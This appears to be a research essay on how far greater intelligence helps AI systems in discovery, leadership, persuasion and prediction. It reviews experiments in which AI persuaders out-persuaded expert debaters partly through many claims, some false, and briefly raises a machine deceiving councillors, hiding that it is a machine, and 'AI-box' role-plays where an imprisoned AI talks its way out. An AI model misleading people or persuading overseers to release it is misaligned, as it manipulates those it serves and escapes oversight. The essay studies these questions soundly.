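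None of these systems posed an important new question or proposed a new theory. The nearest case is a result from August 2026, which Claude found while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis at the request of Anthropic's staff. Claude tried 650 ideas and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it proved something new about the zeros of the zeta function and, according to Anthropic, offered to write this up as a paper. Nobody had asked for that theorem, but number theorists had worked on the subject for decades, so Claude found a new answer within a familiar field of questions.

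The gap may partly reflect what people ask AI systems to do. Companies choose famous problems with checkable answers because success on them is impressive and hard to dispute. There is no similar check for whether a new question is a good one, and finding out can take years. Mathematicians have also had little time to look for new concepts in proofs that run to millions of lines.

### A missing ability or a matter of time?

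This record can be read as support for Zahavy's argument that current systems lack an ability that great discoveries need. No model trained only on old texts has yet derived relativity. The agents in Kirgis's study had spare money, time and good criticism, but still did not rethink their approach. Astra's 172 failed attempts on the harder Erdős problems suggest that giving the same model more chances achieves little once a problem is out of its reach. When people have traced the ideas in an AI proof, they have mostly found familiar ones.

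Alternatively, the gap may be closing as systems improve. In August the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the approaches Claude was then using offered no pathway to the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. Maynard may have been right about those approaches, since the successful one seems to have been different, but few people expected a system to find another so soon. In Kirgis's study, agents that reasoned for longer also wrote better papers, though not good ones. The AI reviewers' criticism could help to train better researchers if the reviewers can recognise good work. The study couldn't test whether they can, because both papers were bad.

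The evidence favors the second reading for mathematical problems that have already been posed, but supports it less strongly for open-ended research. A proof checker gives an AI system a reliable signal of success on each attempt, and no comparable signal exists for deciding which questions are worth asking. We can't infer from rapid progress with such a signal how fast a system would improve without one.

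The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, could help decide between the two readings. Witten thinks that the mass gap, unlike the existence proof, has no earlier work like Balaban's for a system to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system solved it soon with methods new to physicists, it would be much harder to argue that these systems can only finish what people have started.

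## Among people, does higher ability bring influence?

Influence, unlike the correctness of a proof, depends on how other people respond. Greater ability could therefore help with influence less than with discovery, and might even reduce influence. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists' studies of who becomes a leader, how others rate leaders, and how well leaders' groups perform.

### A weak average link

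Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined results from 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's widely cited 1998 review gives a much higher correlation, 0.51, between mental ability and job performance. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that such reviews had overcorrected for range restriction, and estimated the correlation at 0.31.

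It is easier to compare these correlations as probabilities. If ability and leadership follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the more intelligent one is also the better leader with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.27 this is 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. For job performance it is 67 per cent on the older estimate and 60 per cent on the newer one. Leadership may therefore be less of an exception than it first seems, though if Sackett's criticism also applies to the leadership studies, the fairer figure for them is closer to 0.21, or 57 per cent.

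Leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed to others than to their test scores. Seeming clever may win followers, or people may assume that anyone in charge must be clever. Between test scores and other people's ratings of a leader, the correlation in this meta-analysis was only 0.17, according to Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

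### How a leader could be too clever

If ability helps only up to a point and then does harm, its correlation with influence can be weak, because a straight line fitted to a hump-shaped curve is nearly flat. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed such a model in 1985 and summarises it in *Abstracts 1-199*. He built it in stages, using an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16.

In the first stage, a person's influence is the share of the group who are less intelligent. This share is 50 per cent at an IQ of 100, 84 per cent at 116 and 98 per cent at 132, so a higher IQ adds little influence above about 120.

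The second stage adds that followers have to understand their leader. Simonton assumes that people can understand someone up to about one standard deviation above them. If a leader scores z standard deviations above average, the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but can still understand them is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1), where Φ(z) is the share who score below z. This share is largest at z = 0.5, an IQ of about 108.

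In the third stage, members who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault with the leader's ideas, so Simonton subtracts their share:

influence = Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − (1 − Φ(z)).

The maximum is now at z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.19, which is an IQ of 119. The table shows how the parts combine, with rounded percentages.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent than the leader | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Influence |
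|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 69% | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 132 | 98% | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 148 | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The last stage allows for groups with different average IQs. In a group with a mean of 110, the best IQ for a leader is about 129. The peak at 119 therefore shifts with the group's average, unlike the supposed fixed limit of 120 on useful intelligence. The best gap between the leader's IQ and the group's average is smaller if members mainly need emotional support, and larger if they mainly need someone to solve problems.

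### A test on managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the model on middle managers from 30 countries, most of whom worked for seven multinational companies. About eight people rated each manager anonymously, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and the manager's boss. The study covered 379 managers, but only 171 had taken the 12-minute intelligence test. The others had not taken it mainly for practical reasons, such as lack of time.

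The researchers guessed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106 and predicted that ratings would peak 18 points higher, at 124. After they allowed for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, the peak was at about 120. At an IQ of 106, ratings rose steeply with intelligence, and at 130 they fell about as steeply. The curve appeared in eight of the ten kinds of behaviour that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others and setting a strategy. The researchers had also predicted a reverse curve for bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but they did not find one.

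The evidence for the fall is thin. The 171 managers had an average IQ of about 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, about 38 were above the peak and only about ten were above 130. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which falls as steeply as it rises, so ratings that merely levelled off could have produced a peak too. The four-point miss was within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that they may have overestimated the subordinates' ability, or that the managers' work was more about people's feelings than about tasks. With these two adjustments available, the model could fit quite a wide range of peaks.

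Ratings are also different from results, so a manager whose explanations are hard for staff to follow might still make better decisions. According to Scientific American, earlier research found that groups with smarter leaders did better by objective measures. Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that high intelligence is no use to a leader.

Among American presidents, estimated intelligence has a correlation of 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. Yet the brightest presidents tended to win election by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The correlation with historians' ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have to estimate most presidents' intelligence from biographical material. Simonton (2006) did this for 42 presidents in *Presidential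 IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*. A biographer who admires a president may describe him as both clever and successful.

Hereditary monarchs did not have to win anyone's approval to take the throne. Among the 342 European monarchs Simonton studied, the most intelligent were the most famous. However, the number of significant events during a reign accounted for about two thirds of the variation in fame, and events the monarch could hardly control counted about as much as the others.

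### Who reaches office in Sweden

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched Swedish candidates for local and national office with their results on the military tests that most men took at 18 or 19. The average cognitive score, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 5.1 for the population, 5.6 for candidates who lost, 6.0 for local councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the population average and members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113.

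Family background does not explain most of politicians' lead in scores over the population. Their lead over their own brothers was 70 per cent as large.

Psychologists also interviewed the men and gave them a leadership score for traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. The population's average leadership score was 5.3. The table gives both scores for several occupations in 2011, when the politicians' averages were slightly lower than over the whole period.

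| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

An average IQ of 113 in parliament does not mean that ability stops helping there. As with top earners, very able people are too rare to raise the average much. Suppose that each extra standard deviation multiplies a man's chance of entering parliament by the same factor f. With a bell curve of ability, members of parliament would then be ln f standard deviations above the population average, so a lead of 0.84 implies

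f = e^0.84 ≈ 2.3.

A man two standard deviations above average in ability would be more than five times as likely to become a member of parliament as an average man. This assumes that each standard deviation multiplies the likelihood by the same factor, which the averages alone can't show.

These figures also depend on which careers people choose. Someone able enough to be either a doctor or a politician may prefer medicine. Science Norway reports a similar suggestion that many of the most able people may think a chief executive's pay is not worth the pressure and uncertainty.

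In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) examined Swedish chief executives' cognitive ability, height, and personal qualities such as those in the leadership score. On the three combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population. Far more men rank that high than there are large companies to run. In a 2014 draft, they calculated that these traits accounted for less than a quarter of the difference in pay between chief executives and the population.

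### Is social skill part of g?

Academic economists score higher than members of parliament on the cognitive test but lower on leadership. Across Swedish men, the two scores correlate at 0.34, so each explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. The true correlation could be higher, because the psychologists interviewed only men with a cognitive score of 5 or more, or lower, because they saw that score before the interview.

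Other tests suggest that social skill is mostly separate from g. In one, people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Baker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between this skill and intelligence. Adams and colleagues report that chief executives differ from people in other highly skilled professions most in their non-cognitive qualities.

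Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) found that groups whose members were good at reading emotions did better on a wide range of tasks, while the members' intelligence mattered less than one might expect. That result is in dispute because in later experiments individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

A superintelligence would have social skill by definition, despite the low correlations. But those correlations do count against inferring social skill from other abilities. For example, a system that proves theorems may have no special talent for persuading people.

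### A leader who can talk to anyone

The downturn at high IQ is the part of this evidence least likely to apply to machines. In Simonton's model it happens because followers can't understand a leader who is too far above them, and a superior mind could explain itself more simply. If a leader could make themselves understood across c standard deviations instead of one, the peak would move to

z = c/2 + (ln 2)/c.

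With c = 5, the best position is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average instead of 1.2, and with no limit on understanding, there is no peak.

Antonakis and colleagues accept that the limit would disappear if very intelligent leaders could simplify their message and still win acceptance. They doubt that people can do this, because simple language may seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. But that is mainly a problem for someone who has to address everyone in the same words. An AI system talking to people privately can choose different words for each of them, though it might lose some people's acceptance if they compared what it had told them.

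Even without the limit on understanding, influence in the model levels off, because Simonton assumes it depends only on how many people the leader outranks. A system more intelligent than everyone would already have all the influence available in the model, so further intelligence would add nothing. Influence might instead grow with the size of the gap, for example if much better arguments persuaded people who had resisted good ones. Studies of leaders can't settle this, since they cover only the human range, and even skilled human persuaders differ little from one another in controlled tests.

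Trust is a harder limit to remove. Some plans can't be simplified without leaving out the reasons they work, so listeners have to take part of the argument on trust. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was too long for referees to check completely, but mathematicians could accept it once proof-checking software had verified it. A town council can't check a 30-year plan for its economy that way, so it has to rely on the adviser's record and guess at their motives. A good record would help a machine adviser, but greater intelligence alone would not show that its motives were good. A persuasive argument would reassure the councillors less if they thought the machine was clever enough to deceive them without getting caught.

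Shared identity could also remain important. Very intellectual leaders may seem unlike the people they lead, and a machine is even less like those people than any clever colleague is. It could learn to talk like a dockworker, but dockworkers choosing a union leader may want someone who would lose their own job if the negotiations failed. A machine would have to win their support without sharing that risk, or hide that it was a machine. We can't tell from the studies of managers and politicians how much support it would lose, because all the leaders in them were human.

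Leadership also involves competition for a fixed number of positions. Sweden's parliament would still have 349 seats if every candidate became twice as persuasive. These studies therefore partly measure success against rivals. A machine that talks to millions of people doesn't need a position to influence them, so the weak correlation between intelligence and leadership is a poor guide to how many people the machine could persuade.

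The difference between doing well and getting good ratings is more likely to apply to machines too. People can judge a leader only by what they see and understand, and they often can't tell good advice from bad until long after taking it. They would have the same difficulty with a machine whose judgement was better than any human adviser's, and might have to wait years for results that showed it had been right.

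## Can AI out-persuade the best human persuaders?

Experiments can measure how well someone changes another person's mind more directly than a political career can, because a career also depends on rivals, luck and the number of seats to fill. In these experiments, people state an opinion, talk to a randomly assigned persuader, and then state their opinion again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI systems with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they could write much more in the same amount of time.

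### Champions, canvassers and a control group

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting any data. In total, 6,923 paid participants held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, without knowing which it was, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a topic unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the shift in average agreement, in percentage points, compared with the control group. This comparison removes any change caused by answering the same question twice or taking part in a chat.

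The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. To find the first, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The second group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose which positions everyone would argue for. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned about £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with the AI.

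| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
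| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation including coaching, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters were members of the elite group who came back for a second attempt. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, a change that could be due to chance. The last two leads in the table were calculated slightly differently. When both are calculated the same way, coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1.

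No individual clearly beat the AI either. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. These estimates are adjusted towards the average, because someone who did very well in twenty conversations may have been lucky. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates (the coached debaters count twice) were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance.

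### Five times as many words

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, so it had far higher throughput (the amount of text or information a persuader delivers in a given time).

To test how much speed and message length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to about 55 words per message and slowed their replies to about 92 seconds each. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much.

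When the AI wrote fewer words, it also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation at human speed compared with about 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

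The result from the slowed-down AI is the strongest part of this evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to it. They did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the link between claims and persuasion is only correlational. They also don't know why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong.

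A rough calculation suggests that the AI had no deeper insight into its listeners than the debaters did. An AI with a better sense of what would move each listener should have been more persuasive than the debaters with the same number of words. The coached debaters sent 4.7 messages of 59 words per conversation, or about 280 words. The slowed-down AI sent 6.4 messages of 55 words, or about 350, and made 12 checkable claims to the debaters' four or five, but it only tied with them. When the researchers compared people and AI systems that made the same number of claims, the people were 1.4 points more persuasive, though the margin of error just includes zero.

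A tie at human speed is still impressive, since the debaters had prepared for hours on topics they chose. But the AI's advantage in this experiment resembles what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence much more than quality superintelligence.

### How far would more words go?

Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If that pattern continued, another ten points would take about 15 times as many claims, which is more than 500 in one conversation and too many for anyone to read. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At 250 words a minute, a participant who only read for 14 minutes would get through 3,500 words, less than twice as many. Making more claims might therefore add two or three points to a conversation of this length. A much larger gain would have to come from longer conversations or better arguments.

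The AI's speed at producing words would also matter less in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people talk at around 150, and an AI can't talk much faster than that without losing listeners. The experiment may exaggerate the AI's lead even in writing, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. A real campaigner can do both.

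Other experiments give less clear evidence that facts matter. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. Quiz takers followed the AI 68 per cent of the time and the human persuaders 60 per cent. The gap was wider for wrong answers (46 per cent against 35) than for right ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI did better because it expressed more conviction. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, though, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for this did not shrink its lead.

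Adding facts does not seem to make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how much seven AI models could change 19,145 Americans' support for two policies. Telling the models to use facts and evidence did not help overall. It helped Claude and Grok slightly, but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20 points to 11. (These points measure the share of participants who supported the policy, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) Models were more persuasive in conversations where they urged participants to do something, such as contact a representative, but not in those where they gave more sources and numbers. But the models chose their own tactics, and may have urged action mainly when a participant already seemed receptive.

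### Signatures and donations

People can agree with a position without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured real donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

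Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable. The AI persuaded slightly more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

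The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI on donations, so it is unclear whether throughput explains this result as well. There is also some evidence that people's reasons for acting differ from their reasons for changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, participants were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, instructing the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but was the worst for getting signatures.

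The opinion changes came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Reminding people of what they believe and asking them to act on it may be enough to get them to sign. All eight strategies raised the signing rate by 16 to 24 percentage points, so the choice between them made little difference. The most effective strategy combined the other seven.

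A signature or part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so none of these results show that an AI could persuade someone to give away their savings.

### What remained months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants. About two thirds of the people in the first three experiments (2,782) rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

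About 14 per cent of the AI's original effect remained at the follow-up, so some people really had changed their minds and were not just humouring the researchers. People who had skimmed the AI's many claims did not change their minds back faster than people who had a slower conversation with a human. However, the follow-up was not preregistered, and the remaining effect could be as small as 0.4 points.

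When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not donate detectably more than the control group.

An earlier study found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. Together, these results suggest that most of the change disappears within the first few months. A persuader who wants a lasting effect would probably have to keep repeating the conversation, which is much cheaper with a machine than with a canvasser on £140 an hour. Nobody has yet shown that repetition maintains the effect, let alone increases it.

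### Do larger models persuade better?

That earlier study is the largest on what makes an AI persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to the largest available in early 2025.

Persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in the computing used for a model's initial training. At that rate, another ten points would take about two million times as much computing. But developers also change how they train models after that stage, and those changes could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The March version was also more persuasive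 than GPT-4.5, a much larger model.

Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models to persuade. Having a model imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference. They also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points for the open models they tested, and a small model using this method was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

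Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also raised its effect, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling it to appeal to listeners' moral values did worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. So did telling it to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens and invites people to reflect on their own experience. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. The instruction to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims in the newer GPT-4o's output from 78 to 62 per cent. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasiveness.

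The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. These are large effects for one conversation, but 15.9 is much closer to the average model's 9.4 than one would expect if AI were improving as fast at persuasion as at mathematics.

Size is an imperfect measure of capability, and models have improved a lot since. Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in both of their experiments, which allows a rough comparison of older and newer models. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 did about as well as Grok 4. In November, its successor GPT-5 did about four points better. Claude's lead over Grok 4 also grew, from about three points to seven. This suggests that newer models persuade better, though the differences are small enough to be partly chance. On the immigration question, the August models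 also beat a real campaign advertisement by 20 points to 14, although the advertisement lasted under a minute and the conversations lasted several exchanges.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Information about the listener made models only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, though many people who fear persuasive machines expect them to exploit what they know about each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes their age, sex and politics. This added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no version added more than one point.

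The evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it knew basic facts about its opponents, but that other large studies found tailoring added little to a good general message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in only one of two studies. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones, so tailoring can backfire when the persuader misjudges the listener. The field is also young, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation.

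None of these experiments gave an AI nearly as much information about a person as a close friend has. Age and party membership are a poor guide to why someone distrusts doctors or whose opinion they respect. Years of private messages or conversations with an AI assistant might reveal both. Short profiles helped only a little, but we can't tell from that how much far richer ones would help.

### Room above the champions

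The tests all involved typed conversations between strangers, with paid participants. Most measured the effect of a single conversation on a given issue. The tests left out the situations in which people are most open to persuasion, such as getting advice from a trusted friend or family doctor.

Anyone who expects AI to become far more persuasive can therefore argue that the experiments tested it at its weakest. An assistant that had given someone good advice about their health and money for years would have a track record that a clever stranger lacks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how people become attached to AI. About 2,000 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Those whose AI behaved more like a friend felt sadder when conversations ended and relied on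 it a little more. But the friendlier AI's lead in ratings of how engaging it was shrank from 11 points to 4, and letting the AI remember earlier conversations didn't affect how much people liked it. These results measure attachment and don't show whether attached people are easier to persuade.

Repeated contact can also make an AI less persuasive. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI's influence faded as the questions went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Half of the AI's advice was deliberately wrong, and quiz takers apparently learned to distrust it. An AI that was honest for years would avoid this problem until its first lie. The dataset *Talk2AI* (2026), which follows 770 Italians through four rounds of conversations with AI, may help show how influence changes over time.

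One argument for a ceiling on persuasion is that skill seemed to matter little among people. Champion debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random members of the public, despite years of training and much better preparation. Within each group, individuals barely differed after the researchers accounted for chance. In chess, by contrast, a world champion would beat almost any amateur every time. If the best human persuaders gain so little from their skill, greater intelligence might not add much more. Many opinions also rest on loyalties and interests that no argument affects, and influential theories of communication hold that there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded.

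This argument is reasonable for short conversations with strangers, but it has the same weakness as other extrapolations from human ability. People may differ so little in persuasiveness because they all type slowly and know little about the person they are talking to. The slowed-down AI had the same handicaps and no better insight, so we can't tell from its tie with the debaters what better insight would achieve. In the informal "AI-box" role-plays, a volunteer playing an imprisoned AI has sometimes talked another volunteer into releasing it. These role-plays are weak evidence for superhuman persuasion because both players were human, there were few games, and the players usually kept the transcripts secret.

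Repeating the slowed-down test with each new generation of models would help show whether persuasion has a ceiling. If the models kept tying with expert debaters at 55 words per message while improving at everything else, that would be evidence of a ceiling, at least in conversations of this kind. If they began to win, their advantage could no longer come from producing more text.

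## How far can a better mind predict the world?

An AI system that could foresee each listener's reactions would not have needed extra words to win the tests against champion debaters. Better foresight would also help with research and planning, so a limit on prediction would limit much of what intelligence can achieve. In chaotic systems, small errors about the present grow into large errors about the future, which limits how far ahead any mind can predict.

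### Ten more doublings

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds pinball to a comparison of noughts and crosses, which most people can play perfectly, and chess, which nobody can. No pinball player, however clever, can plan the ball's path beyond a few bounces. If each bounce multiplies an error in aim by five, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre grows to 31 millimetres after five bounces, more than the width of the ball.

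Physicists call a system chaotic if small errors in its starting state grow exponentially. A forecast of such a system stays useful for a time

t = (1/L) · ln(tolerated error / initial error),

where L is the rate at which errors grow. The error doubles every ln 2 / L. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/L to the forecast, which is about ten doubling times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement buys ten more days, and a millionfold improvement buys 20. In the pinball example, aiming 1,000 times more precisely buys about four more bounces.

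### Two weeks of weather

The limit for weather seems even stricter than this formula implies. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow fastest in the smallest movements of the air, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If each extension is half the last, as with the machines in Good's argument, the total stays below a fixed limit. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that forecasts seem to have a fixed horizon, no matter how small the initial uncertainty.

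Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this horizon in a conventional physics-based model and in six AI models. They ran each model five times, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements, and measured how quickly the runs diverged. In the most detailed physics-based runs, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. It began growing in storm clouds, and the growth spread to larger weather systems. After about two days, the growth slowed to one doubling a day.

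Selz and Craig then varied the size of the initial differences in a coarser version of the physics-based model. Shrinking them to a tenth of today's uncertainty steadily lengthened the forecast. Shrinking them further helped less and less, and the forecast approached a limit of 12 to 13 days. The exact limit depends on how much error a user will accept.

None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour consistently. Pangu and Aurora showed no limit to how far better measurements could extend a forecast. GraphCast and NeuralGCM showed limits of 15 to 17 days, but mainly because of rounding errors and other numerical noise. NeuralGCM's noise disappeared when the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Selz and Craig argue that the models could not learn the effects of the tiny differences being tested because errors in the training data are about 1,000 times larger. *Butterfly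 Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds that four recent AI models also do not capture the rapid early growth of very small errors well.

AI weather models can improve forecasts within the limit of predictability without representing the process that sets that limit. Pangu slightly outperformed the leading conventional system, and AI models can run 10,000 or more times faster than conventional ones.

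### Tuning a forecast with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used the actual weather of 2020 to adjust the starting states of GraphCast's forecasts so that the forecasts matched it more closely. Over 732 start times, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. For 61 of those start times, they tuned the starting states over 32 days, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and met a common standard of practical usefulness for 27.5 days.

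However, a tuned starting state can compensate for faults in GraphCast as well as measurement errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, four days into the forecast. If the tuning had only corrected measurement errors, Pangu should have improved far more. The version of GraphCast they used also divides the globe into cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, too coarse to represent the storm clouds where small errors grow fastest.

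The table compares these estimates with earlier simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite. The figures are based on different definitions of a useful forecast, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Physics-based model with shrinking initial differences | 12–13 days |
| Earlier physics-based models that simulate storm clouds | About 17 days in mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
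| GraphCast and NeuralGCM, affected by numerical noise | 15–17 days |
| Pangu and Aurora | None |
| GraphCast, tuned with hindsight | 27.5–33 days |

Selz and Craig trust the conventional models more on this question, for reasons that seem strong. Vonich and Hakim have shown that some starting states lead GraphCast to accurate forecasts a month ahead, but they leave open whether anyone could find those states before the weather happens. Even if someone could, the forecast horizon would only roughly double.

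### From the atmosphere to people

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence's abilities would have practically no ceiling. Better instruments can reduce some uncertainty, but not quantum uncertainty, which chaos can amplify until it affects things we can see. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable.

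According to AI Impacts, errors in predicting chaotic neurons typically grow substantially in less than a second. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would therefore soon differ from the original in whatever the chaos affects. A machine that rehearsed a conversation with a simulated listener could not rely on the real one to respond in the same way.

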